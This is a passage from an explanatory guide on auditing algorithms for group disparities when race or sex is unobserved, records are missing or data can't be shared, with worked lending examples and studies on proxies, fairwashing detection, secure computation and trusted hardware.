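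Other researchers try to remove the bias instead of putting bounds on it. The straight-line method is accurate without correction if surname and address are unrelated to the decision among people of the same race. Address clearly matters in lending, so Fisher and colleagues suggest using surnames alone and adjusting the race probabilities for applicants' incomes. In a partly simulated test with Los Angeles mortgage data, this reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents a related method, BIRDiE, which outperformed existing estimators on North Carolina voter data. These methods still assume that surnames are unrelated to the decision among otherwise similar people of the same race, which auditors can't confirm from the lender's file alone.

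### Every gap the data allow

Kallus and colleagues study what an auditor can conclude without such assumptions from two datasets that can't be linked person by person. One gives surnames, addresses and decisions, and the other gives surnames, addresses and race. The researchers prove that the auditor generally can't determine the gap from these datasets, however many records they contain, unless surname and address perfectly predict either race or the decision for practically everyone.

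The auditor can still work out the range of possible gaps. In any district, the number of approved applicants from group B can't exceed the number of approvals or the number of people from group B. It also can't be so low that there aren't enough people from group A to account for the remaining approvals:

- In the north, there were 4,660 approvals among 7,600 applicants, 400 of them from group B. The lender could have approved anywhere from none to all of those 400.
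- In the south, there were 1,040 approvals among 2,400 applicants, 800 of them from group A. At least 240 approvals must have gone to group B, and at most all 1,040.

Group B's approval rate could therefore be anything from 12% to 72%. It could be as much as 56 points below group A's or 19 points above it, so the auditor can't tell which group does worse.

The ranges were also wide when Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies. Every range contained the true gap, but every range also contained zero. In the tax study, Elzayn and colleagues found that ranges of this kind couldn't show whether Black taxpayers faced more or fewer audits.

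Stronger proxies can narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues also examined an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using patients' genetic variants as a proxy for race. With this proxy, the range showed clearly that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients than others. The comparison between white and Black patients remained uncertain.

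But a proxy that predicts race accurately enough to settle an audit also reveals more about each person. Even ordinary BISG uses names and addresses, which the auditor otherwise wouldn't need. The lender can avoid sharing these by running the software itself and supplying only the probabilities. It should round the probabilities, because an exact value such as 63.1579% could reveal a person's combination of surname and neighbourhood.

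### Getting the real labels

The lender could ask applicants for their group in a voluntary survey instead of using a proxy. If it chose 1,000 applicants at random and all of them answered, the estimate of the 15-point gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

Many people won't answer when asked their race or sex. Suppose the lender surveys everyone after telling them its decision, and 40% of approved applicants reply but only 20% of rejected ones. Among those who reply, the approval rates are 75% for group A and 62% for group B, which gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.83, so the lender wrongly passes the four-fifths rule. The auditor can correct this by counting each rejected applicant's reply twice, but not if willingness to reply also depends on group in ways the auditor can't see. Asking before the decision avoids part of the problem, as long as the lender keeps the answers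 away from the people and software that make the decision.

A small survey can also supplement a proxy. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) proposes a way to calculate bounds on the gap between groups, using estimated probabilities of group membership for everyone and real labels for a few people. Its experiments used real labels for 1,500 of 150,000 people. As in the tax study, the labels let auditors test assumptions they would otherwise have to take on trust.

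Another option is for a trusted third party, such as a statistics office, to hold the labels. For the lender, this could work in three steps:

1. The lender gives each applicant a random code and sends the names, addresses and codes to the third party, without the decisions.
2. The third party looks up each person's group and sends the auditor only the codes and groups.
3. The lender sends the auditor the codes and decisions, and the auditor joins the two files and calculates the gap.

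The lender never learns anyone's group, the third party never learns the lending decisions, and the auditor never sees names. This protection depends on keeping the three apart, because a lender that obtained the auditor's file could identify everyone's group. The third party still learns who applied for a loan. Airbnb's arrangement is similar, but its outside partner judges perceived race instead of looking up records. In the tax study, Treasury staff matched the tax and voter records in a separate, secure environment, and the academic researchers received only anonymised results.

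Encrypted linkage avoids sending the names. The lender and the third party use the same secret key to turn each person's identifying details into a code and then match the codes. In simple versions, a misspelt name or an old address produces a different code, so the match fails.

Even without encryption, only 47% of the North Carolina voter and tax records in Elzayn and colleagues' study had a unique match. If rejected applicants are harder to match than approved ones, linkage distorts approval rates in the same way as the survey. The auditor needs to know how many people went unmatched under each decision, and needs some evidence that matching works equally well for both groups.

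## Missing records and who selects the sample

An auditor can count the people who don't answer a survey or can't be matched to a record. But people can also be missing from an audit because the organisation lost, deleted or never exported their records, and the file the auditor receives then looks complete.

### A small sample or an incomplete file

In the earlier example, losing 300 rejected applications from group B raised that group's approval rate from 45% to 53% and the disparate impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.88. The auditor would see no sign of the loss in the other 9,700 records, because every row is genuine and no column has gaps.

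| What the auditor has | Estimated gap | Margin the auditor calculates | Does the interval contain the true 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random records, split evenly | usually between 6 and 24 points | 9 points | about 95% of the time |
| 9,700 records, with 300 rejections missing | 7 points | under 3 points | no |

Auditors can see from the small sample's margin of error that its estimate is imprecise. The incomplete file's estimate is off by 8 points, as large as the typical error of a random sample of only about 240 records, but its narrow margin of error doesn't reflect this.

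Collecting more records helps with a small sample, but an auditor with an incomplete file has to find out who is missing, because that determines the direction of the error. If the lender had lost 300 approvals from group B instead of 300 rejections, the group's approval rate would have fallen to 35% and the ratio to 0.59. In Zaccour and colleagues' experiment, simulated missing values also increased some gaps and reduced others.

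### Facebook's link data

In 2020 Facebook gave approved researchers a dataset covering more than 38 million web links shared on the site. It showed how many users had viewed, clicked or shared each link, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning. Two kinds of omission distorted the data, one documented and one accidental.

The documented omission came from a privacy rule: Facebook left out any link with fewer than about 100 public shares, because links that only a few people share may lead to private material, such as a family's photo album. In *Research note*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this rule using a representative panel of US web users whose clicks the research company Nielsen records. They took 1,000 links that panel members had clicked on Facebook in December 2018 and looked for each one in Facebook's dataset. "Fake news" here means links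 to any of 624 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as false, low-quality or extremely partisan.

| | Share of clicks in the panel | Panel links also in Facebook's dataset | Share of clicks in the panel, those links only | Share of clicks in Facebook's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 39% | 38% |
| Everything else | 74% | 23% | 55% | 52% |

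The panel's 2.5% has a sampling error of only about 1 point, so the dataset of 10 trillion figures overstated fake news fourfold. The overstatement comes from the rule, which keeps about 2 clicks on fake news, 12 on other news and 17 on everything else out of every 100 in the panel (middle columns). Fake news therefore makes up 7% of what remains. People share fake news publicly more often than shopping pages or games, so more of it passes the threshold.

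Facebook had also added random noise to the counts, but the noise did not bias the totals. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the threshold and relying on noise alone. If a link's mere presence could expose someone, Facebook could name the website and leave out the rest of the address.

The accidental omission came to light in September 2021. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the US figures covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had been using the data for two years. Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* reports that Facebook blamed a "technical error". It also quotes a researcher who joined a call with 46 others and said that all their projects were at risk.

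Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem when he compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published on its most popular posts and found that the two didn't match. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) quotes Cody Buntain, another member of the research group, as saying that the researchers should have demanded more effort to show that the data was valid.

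Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note* (2022). Fake news's share of clicks fell from 10% to 7%, because the missing users clicked on it less. The mistake had made Facebook look worse, so an auditor can't assume that missing records always make the organisation look better. The corrected 7% also matches the panel's figure when only links in Facebook's dataset are counted, which strengthens the case that the threshold caused the remaining error. The documented privacy rule therefore distorted this figure more than the loss of half the users did.

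### The follow-up error in the COMPAS data

Outside auditors can also make such mistakes. ProPublica published the Florida data behind its 2016 audit of the COMPAS risk scores. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an error in the file on reoffending within two years. ProPublica had collected arrest records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they were scored by 1 April 2014. It correctly left out people scored later who hadn't reoffended, but kept 998 who had.

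| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high risk | 61% | 52% |
| Did not reoffend, among those scored low risk | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate, black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's best-known finding, that black defendants had a higher false positive rate, still holds without the 998 extra people. All of them had reoffended, and the false positive rate is calculated only from people who didn't. Removing them considerably changed the measures that include both people who reoffended and people who didn't.

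The same error could create an apparent disparity at the lender. Suppose an auditor compares the share of approved borrowers who default within two years, and the true rates are 12.5% in group A and 13.3% in group B. Half of group A's loans and three quarters of group B's are less than two years old. Half of the recent borrowers who will default within two years have already done so. If the file keeps the recent borrowers who have already defaulted but drops all other recent borrowers, the default rate appears to be 18% in group A and 28% in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of less than 1.

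Barenstein found the error by plotting the number of people by the date of their score. Everyone left in the file with a score dated after 1 April 2014 had reoffended. Publishing data lets other people check it, but errors can still go unnoticed if nobody looks for them. This data had been public for three years when Barenstein found the error, and was perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. The company that developed COMPAS had used it to criticise ProPublica without noticing the error.

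### Posts that research interfaces leave out

Large platforms now let approved researchers retrieve public posts through dedicated interfaces. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared what these interfaces return with what users see. They ran two artificial accounts that followed election content, one on Instagram in 2024 and one on TikTok in early 2025, and saved more than 4,000 recommended posts. They then looked for the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces, where about 50% of the Instagram posts and 25% of the TikTok posts were unavailable.

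The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with enough followers, and Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of their posts each version of the rule would exclude:

| Minimum followers | Introduced | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | before November 2024 | 49% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.5% |

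TikTok has no such minimum. It excludes users under 18, but they made fewer than 1% of the posts. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the posts were no longer on TikTok, which probably explains most of the missing quarter. Bekavac and Mayer caution that they can't divide the losses precisely between causes, because neither platform gives a reason when a post is unavailable.

Disappearing posts shrink the sample and bias it. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. If half of the posts in a feed were political, an auditor who collected them a few weeks later would find that only about 40% of the remaining posts were political. Both platforms also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that later become unavailable, so another team can't repeat the analysis on the same data.

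Even when a post was available, much of its metadata (the information attached to it, such as labels and view counts) was missing. In July 2023, TikTok's interface supplied 32 fields, 83% fewer than the 186 its website sent to a user's browser. For one Instagram post, Meta's interface supplied 100 of 236 fields. The names of some missing fields suggest fact-checks, content warnings or restrictions on sharing, which an auditor of content moderation would want. Other missing fields may be trivial, so these counts are only a rough guide to what researchers lose.

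The study shows that an auditor needs a source outside the research interface to discover that anything is missing. It used two accounts that mostly saw political posts during elections, so it can't show how much is missing on other subjects.

### Letting the auditor draw the sample

Data that the audited organisation has selected can look representative and still mislead. The safest course is for someone else to select it. At the lender, this could work as follows:

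1. Before the auditor says which comparisons they plan to make, the lender lists a code, a date and a group for every application it received that year, including withdrawn and incomplete ones. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame.
2. The auditor checks the length of the list against a total from another source, such as a return the lender filed with a regulator.
3. The auditor, or a regulator acting for them, draws codes at random, for example 250 from each group.
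4. The lender supplies those records and gives a reason for each one it can't supply.

Suppose the 300 lost files from group B are still on the list. About 38 of the 250 codes drawn from that group will then have no record, so the auditor can see that records are missing. The auditor can also limit the uncertainty by calculating group B's approval rate twice, counting the missing records first as rejections and then as approvals. The true rate in the sample must be between the two results, here about 45% and 60%.

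If the 300 applications are missing from the list too, the auditor can't find them with a random draw but can detect the gap by comparing totals. Suppose the regulator's figures show 10,000 applications and 5,700 loans, while the lender's list has 9,700 applications and its records show 5,700 approvals. Since the approvals match, the missing 300 must all be rejections. The disparate impact ratio would be 0.92 if they all came from group A and 0.75 if they all came from group B. The auditor can't yet say whether the lender passes the four-fifths rule, but knows that the 0.88 calculated from the file isn't reliable.

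The independent total has to cover every kind of record the list is supposed to include. If a regulator counts only completed applications, for instance, the auditor can't use that figure to detect that the lender left out incomplete ones. The auditor should also plot the records by week, group and decision, as Barenstein did by date, because a faulty export or a change in the rules often shows up as a sudden jump.

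Reasons for exclusions are most useful when the lender gives one for each record. A reason like "duplicate of another application" is easy to check, but "incomplete" could include applicants who gave up after a discouraging phone call. The auditor can ask to see a small random sample of the excluded files in each category.

A random draw also helps protect privacy, because the lender never hands over the other 9,500 records. The 500 people whose records the auditor receives still need the same protection as people in any other file.

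### Checking answers against a second source

A random draw prevents the lender from choosing whose records are audited, but the auditor still relies on the lender for the contents of each record. Auditors rely on an organisation in the same way when they query its algorithm through a special interface it has set up for them. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with only such an interface can't tell whether its answers match the decisions real users get.

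Their two-source audit model adds a second source that the organisation doesn't control, such as the website its customers use. The auditor measures the disparity through the interface and checks some of the answers against the second source. The sources needn't match perfectly. For instance, the interface may state an applicant's sex while the second source gives only a first name. The auditor then has to guess sex from the name, so some honest answers will appear not to match.

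The auditor therefore needs to know how many mismatches to expect. In the researchers' experiment, guesses from French first names were right 94.2% of the time. With 127 checks, an honest organisation would produce about 7 mismatches on average and more than 12 in only about 3% of audits, so an auditor could treat 13 or more as a warning. If a tenth of the interface's answers differed from the real decisions, the auditor would expect about 19 mismatches and get the warning in more than 90% of audits.

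The researchers simulated a biased model that predicts income, with an interface that made it look fair. With a total budget of 750 queries, 127 cross-checks gave a 70% chance of detecting the deception, and about 340 made detection practically certain. The 70% figure applies when 32% of the answers at issue are false, the lowest rate at which the model would have passed an audit that used only the interface. The figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which implies that 127 checks would almost always detect the deception if 32% of the checked answers were false. Auditors should calculate how many checks their own case needs.

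The checks reduce precision only slightly. If an auditor of the lender split 750 queries evenly between the groups, the margin of error on the gap would be 7.1 percentage points. Using 127 of those queries for cross-checks would increase it to 7.8.

The expected number of mismatches must never come from the organisation being audited. If the lender persuaded the auditor that guesses from names were right only 85% of the time, the auditor would expect 19 mismatches in 127 checks, so the 19 that should have looked suspicious would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that no number of checks can make up for this, and compare the rule with the independence required of financial auditors. The accuracy figure should come from a census, a survey or the auditor's own test on people whose details are known.

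A mismatch between the two sources doesn't show why they disagree. Facebook's dataset would have failed a check like this, apparently because of a mistake. The method also assumes that the organisation doesn't recognise the auditor's checks on its public website and treat them differently.

Organisations can make it harder to check their data against other sources. Meta's research interface replaces each post's identifier with a different one, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match posts by other details and check doubtful cases by hand. Other sources can also become unavailable. Allen and colleagues used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for tracking public posts, to confirm the effect of Facebook's threshold. Burnat and Davidson record that Meta closed the tool in August 2024. In August 2021, Facebook also disabled the accounts of a New York University team that collected political ads through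 a browser extension, calling the collection unauthorised scraping.

### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep an organisation from knowing which answers an auditor will check. The auditor and the organisation first agree on a long list of cases. The organisation runs its algorithm on all of them and commits to the results, so it can't change them later. The auditor then draws a random sample from the list and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone look up an entry without revealing which one. Each lookup takes about a tenth of a second in a one-gigabyte database.

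The auditor also needs some cases for which they know the real decision from another source. If the organisation gives a false answer to any of these, the auditor has detected a problem:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × s)^k

Here s is the share of answers that are false, k is the number of known cases, and q is the chance that the organisation doesn't recognise a known case. The organisation can't tell which answers the auditor will read, so it would have to falsify a larger share of them, raising s, to be confident of passing.

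Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detection for an organisation that tries to hide half of its disparity. With 50 known cases, the results were as follows:

| Data and groups compared | Smaller group's share of the list | Ordinary audit | Hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, sex | 40% | 20% | 36% |
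| Twitter posts, language | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the sample often nearly doubles the chance of detection, but that helps little when the chance was tiny. By the same formula, a 90% chance of detection would require about 250 known cases for the credit card data and about 4,000 for the Twitter posts. Small groups again get the least protection, because a few false answers can change their rate. Godinot and colleagues suggest drawing the sample separately from each group to reduce the imbalance.

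If the cases on the protocol's list don't resemble the people the algorithm normally decides about, an organisation can pass the audit without cheating and still treat its real customers unequally. A regulator would probably have to impose the protocol, since it requires the organisation's cooperation.

### Records that people donate

People affected by an algorithm can give auditors a second source by donating their own data. A loan applicant could send the lender's decision letter, or a social media user could share a record of what they saw. The organisation doesn't select this data, but donors choose whether to take part, so they may not represent everyone affected.

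Suppose the lender treats both groups alike and approves 60% of each. Word spreads that it discriminates against group B, and 10% of that group's rejected applicants donate their letters, compared with 5% of everyone else:

| | Letters from approved applicants | Letters from rejected applicants | Apparent approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Group B | 60 | 80 | 43% |

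The auditor would find a false gap of 17 points, with a margin of error under 10. Donations can also hide a real gap if rejected applicants are too embarrassed to take part. Weighting the donors to match all applicants by age or income wouldn't correct either problem, because whether people donate depends on the decision they received and how they feel about it.

Donated letters are much better for checking the lender's file. In the original case, 300 of group B's 1,100 rejections are missing. If ten rejected applicants from group B donate their letters and the auditor looks for each one in the file, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. With ten applicants chosen at random from all 10,000, the chance is only 26%. Self-selection, which ruins an estimate of the gap, can help an auditor find missing records because people who feel wronged are often the ones whose records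 matter most.

This assumes that people with missing records are as likely to donate as other rejected applicants. If the lender deleted applications that were never completed, those applicants may not have received a letter. A missing record shows that the file is incomplete but not by how much, so the auditor would still need the lender's totals.

Matching reduces donors' privacy, because the auditor learns exactly which record belongs to each donor. Donors should know this before they agree. If every letter carries a reference number, the auditor can search the records for that number without sending the lender a list of names, which would reveal who had helped with the audit.

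### Combining several small collections

Consumer groups, employers and hospitals may each hold some records they can't share. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such organisations to audit a language model together. Each queries the model with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of cases and the number of positive decisions in each of two groups.

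The participants should add up their counts before calculating a gap, because averaging their separate gaps can give a different answer. In the earlier example, if one consumer group held all of the lender's small-loan decisions and another held all the mortgage decisions, each would find no gap. The average of their gaps would be zero, but the combined counts would show the overall gap of 15 points.

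Separate collections can be very misleading on their own. Biswas and colleagues divided a set of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who each estimated the gap between how often a model flagged comments about Christians and comments about Muslims as toxic. The middle 90% of the estimates spanned 14 percentage points when the collections were similar and 181 points when they differed greatly. In the second case, many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Donated data could have the same problem if each campaign attracts a different kind of donor.

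Some participants may also report false counts to protect the company. To limit their influence, the method collects counts over many rounds, restricts how much anyone can contribute in each, and gives less weight to participants whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. In tests, even when 49% of participants were dishonest, a moderately or very unfair model never passed as fair. Models close to the threshold were harder to judge correctly because a small error can change the verdict.

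These tests assumed that the dishonest participants didn't coordinate, which may be optimistic if the same company pays them all. They also assumed that the honest participants' records together represented everyone the model serves, but people missing from every collection will also be missing from the combined counts.

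## Analysing data without handing it over

The participants in that joint audit kept their records and shared only counts. An organisation can make a similar arrangement with an outside auditor, who analyses intact records but takes away only the results. Nobody has to blur, suppress or imitate records, so the audit avoids the errors those steps cause. These arrangements differ mainly in whom the applicants, the lender and the auditor have to trust.

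### Secure research environments

A secure research environment is a controlled computer system, sometimes in a locked room, where approved people can analyse records but can't copy them out. National statistics offices, including Britain's Office for National Statistics and the US Census Bureau, run laboratories of this kind for researchers who need records on individual people or businesses. An audit of the lender might work as follows:

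1. The operator of the environment checks who the auditor is and what the audit is for, and the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement.
2. The lender loads pseudonymised records of all 10,000 applicants.
3. The auditor analyses them inside the environment.
4. The auditor asks to take out certain tables. A checker looks for figures that could expose someone and releases the rest.

Checkers often require a minimum number of people behind each figure. With a minimum of 10, the lender's main table would pass because its smallest cell contains 900 people. A table for the branch where three people from group B applied would fail. The checker also has to compare each table with earlier ones, since subtracting one from another can expose a single applicant.

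This rule restricts the auditor much less than suppressing the same small groups in a shared file would. The auditor can still calculate the gap in every branch and export only the number of branches where group B did worse. They can also regroup applicants, look for sudden jumps by date, and notice that 150 of group B's approvals were for smaller loans than the applicants wanted.

The applicants have to trust the auditor, who sees individual records and might recognise the dentist. The auditor has to trust the lender to load complete and genuine records. If the lender also runs the environment and checks the outputs itself, it sees every finding first and could hold back an embarrassing table by claiming it is a privacy risk.

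The Dutch human rights institute did much the same when it analysed childcare-benefit records on the tax authority's premises, which is why it could compare so many subgroups.

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes how existing methods can require researchers to travel to a secure facility, accept significant legal liability and limit what they study. Some companies instead offer a "data clean room", which gives access for a fixed period and then deletes both data and code, making the work hard to repeat. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops an alternative to these methods, but its complaints are reasonable. An auditor should at least insist on keeping the code.

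### Sending the code to the data

With remote queries, the auditor never enters the system that contains the records. The lender puts its file on a server and gives the auditor a mock file with the same columns. The auditor writes code using the mock file and submits it with an explanation. If the lender approves the code, the server runs it on the real records and returns the result, often with random noise added. A verification server works the same way for someone who starts from synthetic data.

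This protects applicants better than a secure environment does, because the auditor sees no real rows. But an auditor who can't see the rows can misunderstand them. Suppose the mock file contains only the decisions "approved" and "rejected", while the real file also contains "approved for less". Code that counts only "approved" would put group B's approval rate at 37.5% instead of 45%, and the auditor wouldn't know they had to decide whether to count "approved for less". The auditor should therefore start by checking which values each column contains, how many are missing and how many records there are per week.

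The best-known trial used OpenMined's software, PySyft. The trial grew out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement that governments and technology companies made after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand to tackle extremist content. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes a year of discussions with several companies, often mediated by governments, before the partners announced a pilot in September 2022. By the end of the first phase in November 2023, four researchers had queried data from LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion.

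*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. LinkedIn supplied 70 million records of what its feed showed users, and Dailymotion supplied 10 million video recommendations. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how concentrated exposure is, from 0 (all items get equal exposure) to 1 (a single item gets all of it).

| Algorithm | Share of exposure going to the top 10% | Gini coefficient |
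|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranking | 25% | 0.31 |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranking | 23% | 0.28 |
| Dailymotion, main algorithm | 75% | 0.68 |
| Dailymotion, second algorithm | 48% | 0.44 |

The two platforms' figures are only loosely comparable, because OpenMined describes LinkedIn's as a distribution across users and Dailymotion's as a distribution across videos. On Dailymotion, the researchers also examined a score for violent and sexual content. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos at all levels of this score, while two others recommended only videos in the lower half. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

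These findings about recommendations are useful, but none shows a gap by race or sex. The closest compares LinkedIn posts with US employment and finds that technology, finance and law appeared at two to three times their share of jobs. Wagh and colleagues treat this as evidence that the system can uncover algorithmic bias. But the difference mostly reflects who uses LinkedIn, since an algorithm that treated every post alike would produce a similar pattern.

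Mock data caused problems here too. LinkedIn's mock file was small and followed a bell curve, while the real data had many extreme values. The researchers couldn't have written working queries without the mock file, but they needed several rounds of requests to correct the wrong expectations it gave them. When each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, these extra rounds leave less of it for the audit itself.

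According to the UK government's case study, *OpenMined*, every result had differential privacy, with a privacy budget that the data owner set. But Wagh and colleagues report that LinkedIn did this, while Dailymotion's staff reviewed each query by hand. Manual review may miss two queries that look harmless separately but expose someone when one result is subtracted from the other.

Remote queries alone don't prove that the server ran the auditor's code on the real data. The auditor has to take the organisation's word for that.

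### Secure multiparty computation

In the arrangements so far, one organisation has all the data. But often the lender has the decisions and another body, such as a statistics office, has the applicants' race, and neither may show its file to the other. Secure multiparty computation lets them calculate an agreed result from both files without learning anything else. *Blind Justice* (2018) proposed using it for fairness checks by a company and a regulator.

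The eight applications from the earlier table show how it works. The lender writes 1 for each approval and 0 for each rejection. The office writes 1 for each member of group B and 0 for everyone else. They could count the approvals in group B by multiplying the two entries for each applicant and adding up the products. They use random numbers to hide their entries from each other while they do this. In all the arithmetic below, they add or subtract hundreds to keep results between 0 and 99, so 101 becomes 1 and −13 becomes 87.

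| Applicant | Lender's entry | Lender's random number | Lender sends | Office's entry | Office's random number | Office sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1 | 37 | 64 | 0 | 23 | 77 |
| Brook | 1 | 82 | 19 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Clark | 1 | 14 | 87 | 1 | 68 | 33 |
| Dunn | 0 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 11 | 89 |
| Ellis | 0 | 6 | 94 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| Ford | 0 | 91 | 9 | 1 | 32 | 69 |
| Grant | 0 | 45 | 55 | 1 | 7 | 94 |
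| Hayes | 0 | 70 | 30 | 1 | 84 | 17 |

1. A helper who has neither file, such as a university, gives the lender and the office their random numbers. The helper also multiplies the two random numbers for each applicant and adds up the products, which gives 29. It splits this total at random into 62 for the lender and 67 for the office (62 + 67 = 129, which becomes 29).
2. The lender subtracts its random numbers from its entries and sends the results to the office. The office does the same with its own entries and sends the results to the lender.
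3. The office adds up the numbers it received for the four people in group B: 87 + 9 + 55 + 30 = 181, which becomes 81. It adds its 67 from the helper and gets 48.
4. The lender multiplies each number it received by its own random number for that applicant. The products add up to 91. It adds its 62 from the helper and gets 53.
5. Both send their totals to the auditor, who adds them: 48 + 53 = 101, which becomes 1.

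So the lender approved one person from group B. The lender states that it approved three people in all, so the other two must be from group A. The office states that each group has four members, so the approval rates are 50% for group A and 25% for group B. The 25-point gap matches the one in the open records.

The office's 81 is the right answer minus the sum of the lender's random numbers for Clark, Ford, Grant and Hayes. The lender can't tell the office that sum because the lender doesn't know who is in group B. The calculation still works because step 4 and the helper's two numbers supply the sum in a hidden form.

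The office received 87 for Clark, which could be an approval with the random number 14 or a rejection with the random number 13. Both random numbers were equally likely, so the office learns nothing about Clark's decision. The lender can't learn the group labels for the same reason. Neither of the auditor's two totals means anything on its own, because the helper split the 29 at random.

For all 10,000 applicants, the two sides would use a much larger range of numbers, and the answer would be 900 approvals in group B. The auditor can combine this with the group sizes (2,000 in group B and 8,000 in group A) and the total of 5,700 approvals to calculate the lender's full 15-point gap in approval rates. The margin of error is the usual 2.4 points because the random numbers cancel completely.

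This protection fails if the helper tells the lender the office's random numbers, because the lender could then recover everyone's group. The lender and the office can avoid using a helper by generating the random numbers jointly under encryption, but that takes more computation. Both sides also have to follow the steps and enter true data. The result can still reveal someone's group, as exact gaps can, so the parties need to fix their inputs in advance, limit the number of calculations, or add a little noise to the answer.

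*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Boston Women's Workforce Council uses multiparty computation to measure pay gaps by sex and race without employers revealing their payrolls. In the researchers' own system, designed for hiring, a third party asks candidates for their details. It splits each answer into two random-looking shares, gives one to the hiring company, keeps the other and deletes the original. Anyone who declines gets a dummy value, so the company can't see who took part.

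Staff at the Spanish job site InfoJobs tested the system on 1,778,532 applications to 8,429 job offers. But InfoJobs acted as the third party itself, and it used only the age and sex that candidates had already given it. The test shows that the method can handle a large company's data, but not whether two organisations would cooperate or how many candidates would tell an outside body their race. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that also depends on volunteers.

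An auditor with their own test cases can use the same technique to query a secret algorithm. *PrivFair* (2022) describes a version in which the company splits its model and the auditor splits the test data. They share the pieces either between themselves or among three outside servers, which keeps the test cases hidden from the company and the model hidden from the auditor.

### Trusted hardware

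Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, or enclave, that even the computer's owner can't look into. The lender and the statistics office could both send their files to one:

1. They agree on a program that matches the files and counts approvals by group, and both inspect its code.
2. One of them starts the program in an enclave, perhaps on a rented cloud computer.
3. The processor issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check that it matches the code they inspected. This step is known as remote attestation.
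4. Both encrypt their files so that only the enclave can read them, and send them in.
5. The program releases the agreed counts and shuts down.

Because the program works on ordinary records inside the enclave, it can fit a complicated statistical model almost as easily as it can count approvals. But everyone must trust the processor's manufacturer. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the evidence is only as strong as the hardware and the manufacturer's system for vouching for it.

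Attestation is also much weaker when one side keeps its code secret. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that an outsider can then confirm that a program with a certain fingerprint is running, but not that it behaves as expected. If the lender's secret code dropped every tenth rejection from group B, the fingerprint would still match. Imamura proposes running automated checks on the source code inside an enclave and tying the results to the same fingerprint. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor in the enclave to examine an organisation's private files and report to the outside verifier. Both sides would then have to trust the AI auditor's judgement as well as the hardware.

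In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* what they believe is the first use of an enclave to test one organisation's secret commercial AI model with another's secret questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from the benchmark consortium MLCommons and covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content. An earlier trial, by the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic, had used only a public model and five public questions.

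The pilot was a safety evaluation, and the paper gives no scores. For a disparity audit, it mainly shows that two organisations were willing, with compromises, to trust an enclave with material they wouldn't show each other. AVERI accepted that Google's model relied on some proprietary code that outsiders couldn't inspect. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own service verified the attestation.

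The guarantee is weaker here because the cloud provider was also the audited organisation. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer don't collude, which is most reassuring when the provider has no stake in the result. A lender's auditor should ask for an enclave in a cloud the lender doesn't run and an attestation check that doesn't depend on the lender.

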